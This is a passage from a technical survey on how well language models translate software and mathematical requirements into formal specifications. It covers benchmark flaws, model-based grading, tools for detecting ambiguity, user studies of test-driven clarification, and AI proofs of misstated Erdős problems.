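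Some of the disagreements were not clearly model errors. For a system that monitors airspeed, the human experts added an assumption, not stated in the document, that the aircraft's weight is greater than zero. The model left it out. The assumption is obviously true, and without it a checker might report a failure that could occur only in a weightless aircraft. But an expert who adds an obvious assumption without recording its source could add a false one in the same way, and the proof would then not cover any case that the false assumption excludes.

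In another case, the model followed a document that was wrong. The document described any difference between three redundant signals as an error, whereas the real system takes a majority vote and identifies the signal that disagrees as faulty. In one case, the team had made the mistake. They had connected part of a check to a constant 0 instead of an operation that adds 1, so the check would have missed inputs above 50. The model's version did not contain this error.

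The human formalization had been public since 2020, so it may have been in Claude's training data. Showing the model the code helps it find the right variables, but may also lead it to describe what the program does instead of what it should do. A bug could then become part of the specification.

### Contracts for programs

A program's precondition and postcondition together form its contract. A program can have many correct contracts, so researchers often test a contract on programs instead of comparing it with an expert's version. They first check it against a correct program. If the verifier rejects that program, the rejection is a false alarm and the contract is too strong. They then check it against faulty programs. If the verifier accepts any of these, the contract is too weak.

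*Beyond Postconditions* (2025) applied both kinds of measure to contracts that language models wrote from plain English descriptions. It concludes that models can write non-trivial contracts that accurately capture the developer's intent. The models' preconditions also let a verifier find 14 real bugs in a set of Python programs and raise significantly fewer false alarms.

A contract that fails the second test can still be useful. For example, the sorting postcondition that an empty list satisfies would catch a program that leaves its list unsorted.

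Postconditions that pass the test can still miss faults, because the test covers only the faulty programs that researchers thought to include. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) created some faulty programs with fixed rules and others with a language model. A noticeable fraction of the postcondition sets that caught every fault from one source missed faults from the other. Depending on the setting, 43% to 52% of GPT-5's sets were correct for the original program, but only 18% to 30% also caught all the faults. One postcondition in the study requires a function to return "false" when a web page element contains no other element, so a program that always returns "false" satisfies it.

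Beg and colleagues conclude from 35 papers that models are more reliable with short assertions than with complete contracts. That fits these results, because an assertion only has to be true at one point, while a contract also has to exclude everything the program should not do.

### Why the scores can mislead

Most of these scores treat the experts' formula as the truth, but experts make mistakes too. One requirement in the Req2LTL study states that while an aerospace system uses two navigation modules, its attitude angle must be the weighted average of their readings, unless the system switches to one module or GPS returns. With short names, the two formulas are:

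- Experts: G (dual → (average U (single ∨ gps)))
- GPT-4o: G ((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → average)

The study counts GPT-4o's formula as wrong, partly because it has no "until". The experts' formula does use "until", which requires its second condition to become true eventually. Their formula therefore forbids the system from using both modules indefinitely without GPS, which both the English and GPT-4o's formula allow. Many students in the LTL experiments also overlooked this requirement of "until".

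Reference formulas also differ between papers. For the benchmark sentence "If a holds then c is true until b", Ma, Wen and colleagues give G (a → (c U b)), while Ma, Liang and colleagues give the same formula without the G ("always"). Newcomb and Ochoa counted all 30 answers to their first requirement as correct, including GPT 5.2's, printed as (f ∨ ¬a) → X e. This formula also lacks a G, unless the requirement concerns only the system's first step.

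Other "errors" are reasonable readings of vague sentences. Under one requirement, a control system must start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible" after a command. Req2LTL translated this as "eventually", but the experts wanted "at the next step". The sentence specifies neither, so this counts here as ambiguity rather than a translation error.

Benchmark sentences are often much simpler than real requirements. Ma, Wen and colleagues found that academic test sentences averaged 15 tokens (words or parts of words), while their industrial requirements averaged 44. Only 10% of the academic sentences had two or more layers of nested conditions, compared with 63% of the industrial ones. With GPT-4o, nl2spec scored about 90% on the academic sentences and 56% on the industrial ones. The academic sentences are also public, so the answers may have been in the models' training data.

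Checking formulas by hand is slow, so researchers often have another language model grade them. The clearest evidence on this practice comes from mathematics. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) studied translations of 488 competition problems into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. An automatic judge used one model to translate each formal statement back into English and another to compare the result with the original problem. The table shows the accuracy of two translation models on the test half of the problems, as graded by this judge and by human Lean experts.

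| Translation model | Attempts per problem | Automatic judge | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |

The judge was far too generous with 128 attempts and too strict with one. Even if a judge wrongly accepts only 3% of bad translations, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 98% chance (1 − 0.97¹²⁸) of accepting at least one of 128 bad ones. The human experts reviewed only the first translation that Lean accepted as well-formed, so part of the gap at 128 attempts may exist because the judge and the experts graded different sets of translations. Ospanov and colleagues also report that the judge treated small differences as negligible even when they changed the meaning. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, cite a similar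 gap, 97% against 67%, and argue that researchers cannot yet leave grading entirely to language models. The two papers share an author, so they are not independent evidence.

Newer judges can err in the opposite direction, by rejecting correct translations. Aruta and colleagues had experts label 598 translations and compared the labels with six models' verdicts. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the models disagreed. Llama 3.3, an older open model, agreed with the experts 82% of the time, and GPT-5.4 only 57%. GPT-5.4 often rejected correct formulas because a term had a slightly different name, such as "patient_discharged" instead of "discharged". Requiring an exact match with the reference would be stricter still, since about 69% of the correct answers GPT-5.4 gave when it was shown no examples differed from the reference in form. Grading by models can therefore inflate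 or deflate a score, and a reader cannot tell which unless humans check a sample.

### Kinds of error, and how they compare with people's

Most translation errors in these studies fall into four groups. People have made mistakes of each kind too.

| Error | Example from a model | Example from people |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong terms | flagSPS instead of flagSP | A constant 0 instead of an operation that adds 1 |
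| Wrong timing | "Immediate" became "eventually" | Leaving out "always" |
| Missing conditions | A rule for callers that covers only the speaker | Mars Polar Lander's missing altitude limit |
| Invented content | Formulas for descriptions that contain no checkable behaviour | The assumption that the aircraft's weight is above zero |

Newcomb and Ochoa recorded 137 errors in the incorrect formulas, some of which had more than one. Of these errors, 49 involved terms, but 20 of those were matters of style, such as defining a term and never using it. In 32 cases the model left out part of the requirement, in 18 it omitted a temporal operator, and in 7 it added a logical consequence that the requirement did not imply. Another 23 errors made the formula too weak, so that it could be true even when the system broke the requirement.

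People seem to have more trouble with the logic itself than models do. In the LTL experiments described earlier, researchers who had used LTL got 28% of their formulas wrong, even though the sentences were short and about coloured lights. Models tend to do well on sentences like these. No study here gave people and models the same requirements, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Engineers have an advantage over language models in interpreting terms and unstated conditions, because they know the system or can ask someone who does. They would be unlikely to confuse two signals they work with every day. For example, the team formalizing the aircraft engine's requirements could ask the company's scientists. AeroReq2LTL, by contrast, produced a formula for all 79 satellite requirements, including the three that the experts had declined to formalize.

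## Whether language models can detect ambiguous or missing requirements

A translator that returns a formula for every sentence does not show engineers where it resolved an ambiguity or filled a gap. People also resolve ambiguities and fill gaps without noticing, as the students in the Tamagotchi experiment did, but a person who suspects a problem can ask about it. Researchers have tried to get similar warnings from language models, mostly by comparing several of a model's formulas with each other, and sometimes by asking the model whether a sentence is defective.

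### Formalizing the same requirement several times

The tool VERIMED looks for ambiguity in requirements by using the variation in a language model's answers from one attempt to the next. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) tested it on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine.

The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives one requirement and a fixed list of 85 variables, such as the temperature of the dialysis fluid. It writes a formula for the requirement five times, with no memory of its earlier attempts. A solver, which is a program that finds values satisfying a formula or proves that none exist, then compares the formulas in pairs. For two formulas A and B, and background facts C (for example, that flow rates are never negative), it looks for a state of the machine that satisfies

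C ∧ A ∧ ¬B

and then for one that satisfies C ∧ B ∧ ¬A. If neither exists, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise the solver returns a concrete state that one formula allows and the other forbids, and VERIMED flags the requirement.

One requirement is that the temperature of the dialysis fluid must be "within 33 to 40°C". Hall and Eiers illustrate the method with three formulas for it: 33 < T < 40, 33 ≤ T ≤ 40 and 33 < T ≤ 40. The solver returns 33 °C and 40 °C, the temperatures at which the formulas differ. The model then uses these temperatures to rewrite the sentence, here by adding the word "inclusive", and the process repeats until all five formulas agree.

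VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements (19%), and all 12 converged after the model rewrote them. Some of the more detailed figures do not fit the procedure. The paper lists 14 different formulas for one requirement, but five attempts cannot produce that many. It also reports that only 44% of pairs agreed before the rewriting, but the 52 unflagged requirements alone should have made it at least 81%.

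Convergence shows that the model interprets the new wording consistently, but not that the wording means what the stakeholders intended. The process stops as soon as the formulas agree, so picking a reading at random and stating it precisely would also end it. No clinician or manufacturer took part in the experiment, and several of the rewrites changed what the machine must do.

| Original requirement | Model's rewrite | Effect |
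|---|---|---|
| The pump doses anticoagulant at the set rate or set volume | It doses at exactly the set rate | The set volume has disappeared |
| Once someone confirms that the dialyzer is empty, the blood pump cannot start | The pump cannot start or keep running | A running pump must now stop |
| The air limit is 0.2 mL for flows of 0 to 200 mL/min, and 0.3 mL for 200 to 400 | The lower range includes 200 and the upper range does not | The stricter limit applies at exactly 200 |
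| If the fluid-removal pump runs backwards during initiation, the machine enters bypass and sounds an alarm. The backward volume shall not exceed 400 mL | All three responses apply under the same conditions | The 400 mL limit may no longer apply at other times |

The third rewrite is sensible because if both ranges included 200, the limit would have to be 0.2 and 0.3 mL at once, which is impossible. The first is more worrying because the original explicitly mentions the set volume. Hall and Eiers intend a user to review the final wording, but a reviewer who sees only a clear sentence about the set rate has little reason to ask about volume. It would be safer to show the reviewer the original sentence and the states where the formulas differed.

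Nobody had established which of the 64 requirements were really ambiguous, so the 12 flags are not a detection rate either. Some flags may reflect the model's instability rather than ambiguity. Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, found that rewording mathematical statements, while largely keeping their meaning, changed how often older models' formalizations compiled. VERIMED could also miss ambiguities that its logic cannot express. Its formulas describe the machine's state at a single moment, so they cannot distinguish between a response that must come immediately and one that must come eventually, a major source of disagreement among the practitioners Fischbach and colleagues surveyed. The list of variables is also fixed, so whoever wrote it has already decided what many of the terms mean.

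### When the attempts share a mistake

Comparing attempts works only if the model's mistakes differ. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a repeated mistake. The task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. In the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 the answer is 1, counting positions from 0. Qwen3.6-Flash, a small and fast model, formalized this task 30 times. Five of its formulas were correct. Eight made the same error of permitting −1 even when a suitable position exists. The other 17 matched neither group.

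A vote would therefore choose the wrong formula. It is too weak to rule out a program that stops searching one position too early and so returns −1 for this list.

More attempts would make the vote worse. Suppose the model's true rates are 8 in 30 for the wrong formula and 5 in 30 for the right one. The wrong formula would then get more votes than the right one about 75% of the time with 30 attempts, and more than 99% of the time with 300. Voting removes random errors, but it reinforces an error that the model makes more often than it gives the right answer.

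Dai and colleagues try to make specifications less likely to share the same error by having the model formalize each task in two languages with different structures. Their software first collects ten formulas in ordinary logic and cuts them into fragments, which become the building blocks of the two languages. For "if p then q", one language might have two blocks, "if p then …" and "q", while the other has three, "if … then …", "p" and "q". Both languages can express the same formulas, but the model has to assemble them differently. The model writes ten specifications in each language, and the software accepts one only if a solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

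The researchers compared this method with voting and with round-trip checks on two sets of programming tasks. They counted a specification as correct if it allowed the expected outputs and rejected the wrong outputs from a collection of faulty programs. The table averages their results over three model settings.

| Method | Easier tasks with an accepted specification | Accepted specifications that were correct | Harder tasks with an accepted specification | Accepted specifications that were correct |
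|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 73% | 58% | 49% | 44% |
| Round-trip check | 65% | 55% | 52% | 29% |
| Two languages | 30% | 67% | 9% | 58% |

Using two languages made the accepted specifications more likely to be correct, but left most tasks without one. Leaving them without one was largely justified, because the initial formulas included a correct one for only 39% of the easier tasks and 13% of the harder ones. Even so, a third or more of the accepted specifications were wrong. With Qwen on the harder tasks, the wrong ones were either too strong or too slow for the solver to check. Engineers are more likely to notice a specification that is too strong than one that is too weak.

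The effect on shared errors was modest. Among pairs of wrong formulas, the proportion that were wrong in the same way fell from 25% to 22% on the easier tasks and from 10% to 6% on the harder ones. Some of the improvement in the table probably comes from accepting fewer formulas. Both models were small. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes could still be shared.

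The method also exposed an ambiguity that voting would have hidden. One task asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word, but doesn't specify the result when the word to look for is empty. In ordinary logic, the largest group of formulas, 13 of the 22 valid ones, evaluated to true for an empty word, and only 2 belonged to the group that evaluated to false. In one of the new languages, all ten formulas evaluated to true, while in the other, eight of ten belonged to the false group. Someone who had seen only one of the new languages would have found strong agreement on a question the task leaves open, so agreement can come from the notation as well as from the requirement.

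### Translating the formula back into prose

In a round-trip check, the model formalizes a sentence, translates the formula back into prose, and formalizes that prose without seeing the original. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applied this check to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

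At first, between 45% and 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the area of law. When a rule failed, a model judged which of the three translations was wrong and repaired it, up to three times. This raised the pass rate to between 79% and 86%. GPT-5.2 was poor at locating the error. It selected the first translation for repair in 83% of traffic repairs and 97% of wildlife repairs, largely because it was instructed to examine that step first. When Claude located the errors in GPT-5.2's translations, 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the wildlife rules passed.

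Passing is only weak evidence of a faithful translation. Amrollahi and colleagues separately used a small language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. The model classified the two as contradictory or unrelated for about 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. Because the small model makes mistakes with legal text, one of the researchers also examined 25 of Claude's formalizations without knowing which had passed.

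| Round-trip result | Faithful | Minor flaw | Serious flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed (14) | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Failed (11) | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The check caught three of the four flawed formalizations, but 8 of its 11 alarms were false. A faithful first formula can fail the check if the model makes a mistake translating it back. With one judge and so few rules, these figures give only a rough idea of the check's accuracy.

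The round-trip check's main weakness is that it can miss a condition dropped in the first translation. If that translation omits an exception for emergency vehicles, for example, the back-translation won't mention the exception, and the second formula will probably omit it too. The formulas then agree although both are wrong. The check is also poorly suited to detecting ambiguity, because the first formula already encodes one reading and a good back-translation states that reading clearly. Hall and Eiers ran a round-trip check on their dialysis requirements, apparently in the original wording, and all 64 passed, including the 12 that VERIMED had flagged.

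### Testing a specification with wrong outputs

Comparing formulas with one another shows only whether they agree. Another method compares a specification with examples of what the program should do. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a test that needs no program, only some inputs with their correct outputs. Software first checks that the specification allows each correct output. It then alters the output and checks that the specification rejects the result. The first check finds specifications that are too strong, and the second finds those that are too weak. (Lahiri calls a specification that passes the second check "complete", whereas Dai and colleagues call it "sound".)

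Expert reviewers labelled one specification written by GPT-4 "strong", although it accepted a wrong output. The specification was for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, and no element to occur twice in the result. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct output is 2, 3. If the automated test changes this output to 2, 5, the specification rejects it because 5 is not in the first list. But if the test changes it to an empty list, the specification accepts it because there is no element to break either rule. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixes the specification, so that an element is in the result exactly when it is in both lists. In the same evaluation, the test exposed three specifications that people had mislabelled and two with inconsistencies from copying and pasting.

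Like the tests of contracts on faulty programs, this test can miss mistakes that nobody thought to include. It also depends on where the correct outputs come from. Lahiri gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one 2, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing both, which gives 1, 3, 4. If the user supplies the expected output, a specification with the wrong reading fails the test. If a language model supplies both the output and the specification, both may contain the same misreading, and the specification will then pass.

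Examples from stakeholders can reveal a need that no document mentions. Someone who expects the common elements in alphabetical order may write them that way without stating a rule, and a test that shuffles the output would show that the specification allows any order. But this approach works better for programs that turn an input into an output than for a braking system, whose behaviour depends on a long sequence of events in the world.

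### Listing the readings, or asking about them

Instead of waiting for different readings to turn up in repeated attempts, software can try to list them all. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, use a parser, a program that works out how the words of a sentence fit together, and keep up to 40 of its analyses. Fixed rules turn each analysis into a formula and merge the duplicates. For the instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", the result is two formulas:

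- F[0,10] B ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A)
- F[0,10] (B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A

The first allows a robot to drive through A on its way to B, while the second requires it to stay out of A whichever destination it chooses.

The researchers tested five ambiguous sentences that had 14 readings in total. Their method found all 14, while ChatGPT, when prompted to list the readings, found 11 and added three formulas that matched none of them. The comparison favours their method, since they wrote its rules for this small vocabulary and decided which readings counted. Its parser cannot detect ambiguity that comes from a word's meaning or a missing time limit.

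The parser also scores each reading, but a reading with a low score may still be the one the user meant. One instruction gives a robot 10 seconds to get to B and then 15 seconds to get to C "while avoiding A". The parser gave 99% to the reading in which the robot has to avoid A only after reaching B, and 1% to the reading in which it has to avoid A for the whole trip. If A is a hazard, the user could well have meant the second reading, but software that discarded unlikely readings would never show it to her.

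A model can also check a sentence directly and generate questions for the user about any defects. ClarifySTL, a tool by Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), first checks for vagueness (missing times, numbers or conditions) and then for ambiguity. If a sentence is ambiguous, the tool generates several formulas from it, translates them back into prose and compares the results to identify what the user needs to clarify. Unlike VERIMED, it leaves the choice of interpretation to the user.

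The researchers tested how well different judges detected defects. The table shows some of their results. "Found" is the share of defective sentences that the judge flagged, and "right" is the share of its flags that were correct. The non-experts were three computer science students with basic training in STL.

| Judge | Vagueness found | Vagueness flags right | Ambiguity found | Ambiguity flags right |
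|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 67% | 56% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 70% | 69% | 54% | 53% |
| Non-experts | 80% | 79% | 72% | 72% |
| Models trained for this task | 92% | 90% | 91% | 92% |

Each defective sentence in the collection had a matching sound version, so the general models did little better than chance at detecting ambiguity. Those models are now old, and current ones may do much better. The trained models' scores may partly reflect an ability to recognize GPT-4o's rewriting, because GPT-4o created the defects in both the training and test sentences by rewriting sound ones. The trained models did about as well on defective sentences from two existing collections, which suggests that they learned more than that. But those collections are also largely synthetic, and their sentences are about signals called x₁ and x₂ rather than machines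 that stakeholders know.

The paper's own worked example shows how meaning can get lost even after the right questions. A requirement says that if x₁ exceeds 0.2 during seconds 10 to 150, x₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. ClarifySTL asks by what value x₂ should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

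F[10,150] (x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30] (x₂ < 0.5).

The formula misstates the user's answers to both questions. It requires x₂ to stay below 0.5 rather than to fall by 0.5. Because G[0,30] counts from the start of the run, the formula constrains the first 30 seconds even if x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100.

### Missing requirements and false assumptions

The methods differ in which of the five patterns of loss they can catch.

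| Method | Ambiguity | Translation error | Missing requirement | Elicitation error | False domain assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated formalization | If the attempts differ | If the attempts differ | No | No | No |
| Two languages | If they favour different readings | If it doesn't recur in both | No | No | No |
| Round-trip check | Rarely | If it doesn't recur | No | No | No |
| Altered outputs | If a stakeholder supplies the examples | If a test exposes it | If an example happens to show the need | If a stakeholder supplies the examples | No |
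| Listing the parser's readings | If it lies in the sentence structure | No | No | No | No |
| Asking a model about defects | Sometimes | No | From general knowledge | From general knowledge | From general knowledge |

Comparing the formulas a model writes from a text cannot reveal a need that the text never mentions. Suppose two railways give a model the same sentence about lowering the gate at a level crossing. One cares only about trains and gates, while the other also needs the gate not to trap cars on the track. The model receives identical text in both cases, so its formulas will agree or disagree equally often, and comparing them cannot show which railway has left something out, however many the model writes.

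Comparing several formalizations of the same requirement can sometimes reveal an omission. The software requirements for Mars Polar Lander did not specify when the two touchdown readings had to occur. Formalizations in temporal logic might have differed on this point, and a solver could then have returned a case in which both readings came before the final 40 metres. An engineer who knew about the false signals from the legs might have recognized the danger. At Warsaw, by contrast, the condition for reverse thrust was precise, so a model would probably have formalized it the same way every time.

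To find a need that left no trace in the text, a model must use outside knowledge. A model trained on descriptions of many level crossings could well flag that cars are missing. But test results so far are not encouraging. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) measured how often off-the-shelf models missed defects in requirements, using the quality criteria of INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers. The models missed every violation of necessity (whether a requirement is needed) in every run. They were very poor at detecting incorrect requirements, highly unreliable at detecting incomplete ones, and middling at detecting ambiguous ones. A need that the whole document omits should be harder to spot than a gap in a single requirement.

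Detecting missing requirements is difficult partly because it is hard to decide what counts as missing. *HiddenLens* (2026) defines hidden assumptions as unstated details that a competent software architect would have to assume to implement a requirement correctly. These depend on the application, its surroundings and the people involved, so the same sentence may be adequate for one project and incomplete for another. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) starts from the code instead, and has the model list the choices it made that the request did not settle, along with the alternatives. For example, if a request to store passwords doesn't say how to hash them, the model might pick MD5, an outdated method, over the more secure bcrypt.

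Such a list could help a stakeholder, but a complete one would be endless. A program for a login page also involves choices about how many attempts to allow, how long a session lasts and what colour the button is, and any of these could matter to somebody. The user will stop reading if the tool reports every choice, so it has to report only a few and predict which ones she cares about.

Wrong requirements are no easier to detect from the text alone. Hall and Eiers put one deliberate fault into each of their 64 dialysis requirements, such as a changed limit or the wrong action. In one case, the machine was supposed to disconnect and sound an alarm when the fluid fell below 33 °C, and the faulty version required the opposite. After each change, a solver checked whether the whole set was still consistent. It always was, so this check caught none of the faults. Comparing each faulty formula with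 the original exposed 63, but in a real project, nobody has a correct original to compare with.

Another of their checks came closer to questioning a domain assumption. The solver reported that one requirement was redundant, meaning that the others already implied it. This requirement tells the machine to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the returning blood falls below a limit. Another requirement states that the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, in which case the alarm would never be needed. But that requirement describes how the pressure should behave, and the alarm is there for cases in which it doesn't. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the solver had treated a wish as a fact. An engineer could find the mistake by asking why the alarm seemed redundant, but deleting it would leave patients unprotected.

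The solver could produce this question only because the document contained both statements. Nothing in the braking logic at Warsaw contradicted the assumption that an aircraft on the runway has its weight on both main gears. A model could flag an assumption like that if it had enough knowledge of crosswind landings, or if someone gave it test reports and accident records along with the requirements. The Mars Polar Lander project had a record of the false signals from its 1997 leg test, but rereading the software requirements would not have revealed it.

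## Studies of people specifying software with language models

Stakeholders often know things that the documents leave out, so software that questions people can draw on more information than software that only reads the documents. The specification then also depends on what people tell the software and how carefully they check what it writes.

### Clarifying a request with tests

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a tool that follows up a request for a program with short questions. A language model writes many candidate programs and many tests, each test pairing an input with a proposed output. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and chooses the test that splits the candidates most evenly. The user says whether the proposed output is right, and TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer. After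 a few rounds, the user receives the remaining programs and the approved tests, which form a small partial specification.

Lahiri, one of TiCoder's developers, gives the example of a request to find the shared elements of two lists. In the first test, the lists are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 and the expected output is 2, 3. The user approves it. In the second, the lists are 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 and the expected output is 2, 2. The user rejects this test because she wants each shared element only once, which she did not say in her request.

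TiCoder scores each test by dividing the candidates into those that pass and those that fail, then dividing the size of the smaller group by that of the larger. Suppose six of ten candidates repeat shared elements and four don't. All ten pass the first test, so it scores 0. The second test splits them six to four, so it scores 4/6, or 0.67, and TiCoder would ask about it first. The first test becomes useful if an additional candidate fails it, for example by always returning an empty list.

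The two answers still don't fully specify what the user wants. Rejecting 2, 2 does not establish that the right output is a single 2. Approving 2, 3 eliminates any program that returns 3, 2, even if the user doesn't care about the order. And if all ten candidates repeated shared elements, the second test would score 0, so there would be no reason for TiCoder to ask about it.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers on three short tasks. Each task had five candidate programs, one correct and four containing mistakes that GPT-3.5 had made. Participants had to decide which, if any, of the programs they saw was correct. Each person did one task without tests, one with yes-or-no questions about two tests, and one in which they supplied the tests' outputs themselves.

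| Result | No tests | Yes-or-no questions | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental workload (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Confidence (0–20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% was not. Both forms of TiCoder significantly reduced the reported workload. The differences in time and confidence were not significant.

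The main result is a rise from 6 correct judgments to about 13, out of only 15 in each column. Easier guessing can explain a little of this rise without any better understanding, because correct answers to the tests left three or four candidates instead of five. Lahiri calls the participants professional developers, but nine of the 15 were academics.

A more important limit is that the researchers told participants what each program should do and answered questions about it. One task in the original benchmark was to recognize text containing "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore", which doesn't specify how many sequences. The study's version specified two sequences and a single underscore, which removed an ambiguity that TiCoder is meant to expose. The experiment shows that tests help people recognize code that matches an intent they already know. It provides only weak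 evidence that tests help people express an intent. Participants without tests struggled to ask about a confusing phrase until they made up an example, while those with tests could point to a test.

The researchers also ran TiCoder on two sets of benchmark tasks, with a reference program answering perfectly in place of a user. On one set, GPT-4's first suggestion was correct 67% of the time without questions, 82% after one yes-or-no question and 84% after five. The paper reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points when the simulated user supplies up to five outputs, but the results in its table average about 34. Gains were smallest, at 16 to 22 points, for the three strongest models, which had less room to improve. Current models would probably gain even less on such simple tasks.

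### Models as interviewers

Unlike TiCoder, which needs a request to start from, an interviewer has to find out what to request. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) notes that most research on language models in this area concerns preparing interviews or analysing them afterwards, and relatively little concerns the interview itself.

*LLMREI* (2025) describes a chatbot that conducts entire requirements interviews. In 33 simulated stakeholder interviews, it made about as many errors as human interviewers, drew out a large portion of the requirements, and adapted its questions to the conversation. The researchers expect it to be most useful when a project has too many stakeholders for analysts to interview.

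A chatbot and an analyst may make similar numbers of errors but not the same ones. Using both would uncover more needs if they tend to miss different things, but the second interview adds little if both accept a plausible misreading without question, as the analyst did with the baby swing. Researchers can calculate the share of requirements found only if they have a list of the requirements, and real stakeholders have no such list. In the smart-lift interview, both people missed the issue of certification. A model that had learned about lift regulations might have raised it, but only a test with real gaps in people's knowledge would show how often models catch such omissions.

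*Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (2025) compared requirements from a model with those from a human expert, under limits on time and prompts. Evaluators rated the model's requirements 1.12 points higher on alignment, and they also tended to be more complete, by 10.2%. Such ratings are good evidence about the needs evaluators had in mind, but weaker evidence about completeness, because evaluators won't mark a list down for omitting something they haven't thought of either.

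### Whether people trust the output too much

In the capture-the-flag experiments, people often approved faulty formulas even when nobody had told them that a model wrote the formulas. The problem would be worse if people over-trusted fluent specifications from a capable model and checked them less carefully.

One task in the TiCoder study was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output approved it, but when participants had to supply the output themselves, half answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the model had proposed 3, some people might have approved that too. Approval can therefore look like independent confirmation when the proposal has influenced the answer.

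In another task, however, both proposed outputs were wrong, and everyone who saw them rejected them. One proposal was that "Hello_world" consists of lowercase letters and an underscore, which is easy to recognize as false. Only about five people saw each version of a task, so these results show what can happen but not how often.

In TiCoder, a wrong answer removes every correct program from the list, so the user cannot notice the mistake by reading the code. Participants who supplied outputs were about as confident as those who answered yes or no, but they were right less often.

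The comparison of models with human experts found a different bias. Users tended to think humans had produced the solutions they considered better aligned. They apparently expected less of models, which might make them more careful with work they know a model wrote. But they would not apply that caution to a model's work if it looked good and they believed a person wrote it. A direct test of over-trust would give reviewers the same faulty specification, tell half that a model wrote it and half that a colleague did, and count how many in each group found the fault.

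### AI proofs of misstated problems

The best-documented cases from real use come from mathematics, where AI systems prove formal statements of open problems and experts discuss the results in public. Many of the problems come from Paul Erdős, who posed more than a thousand. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, and contributors to the Formal Conjectures project translate them into Lean.

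On 30 November 2025, news spread that Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, had proved Erdős problem 124 by itself. In Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied within an hour that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was right. About two and a half hours later, Bloom explained that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem and Aristotle had solved the easier one.

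In both versions, the question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. The easier version allows the zeroth power of each base, which is 1, so the available numbers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. By Brown's criterion, every whole number is a sum of entries from a list, each used at most once, if the list starts with 1 and each later entry is at most 1 more than the sum of all earlier entries. This list meets the condition. The harder version excludes the 1s, so the list starts at 3 and the criterion does not apply.

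The harder version appeared in a 1996 paper by Erdős and three colleagues, and the easier one in two later collections of his problems. Bloom suggests that Erdős may have miswritten the problem in the collections, but calls this speculation. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him. If Bloom's guess is right, this was an elicitation error. The Lean version also contained an unintended condition, but Aristotle's proof did not rely on it, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about the translation project.

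In other cases, the answer depends on a single word. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, discuss an AI system that settled nine formal statements from seven Erdős problems, but they count only four of the problems as unambiguously solved. Problem 741 involves the "density" of a set, which is the share of whole numbers that belong to it. As one counts further, this share may approach a single value or keep fluctuating between an upper and a lower value. The AI system disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open. Either proof may therefore be correct without answering the intended question.

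Researchers have sometimes corrected a formal statement before announcing a result. *h1* (2026) reports that an AI prover proved eight open problems, two of them after repairs to the formal statement. One statement used a property of a network instead of the same property of the network's complement, which links exactly the points that the original does not.

### How often the statement is wrong

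*Formal Conjectures* counts 291 unfaithful statements that contributors have fixed in a collection of about 7,500.

| Origin of the mistake | Statements fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
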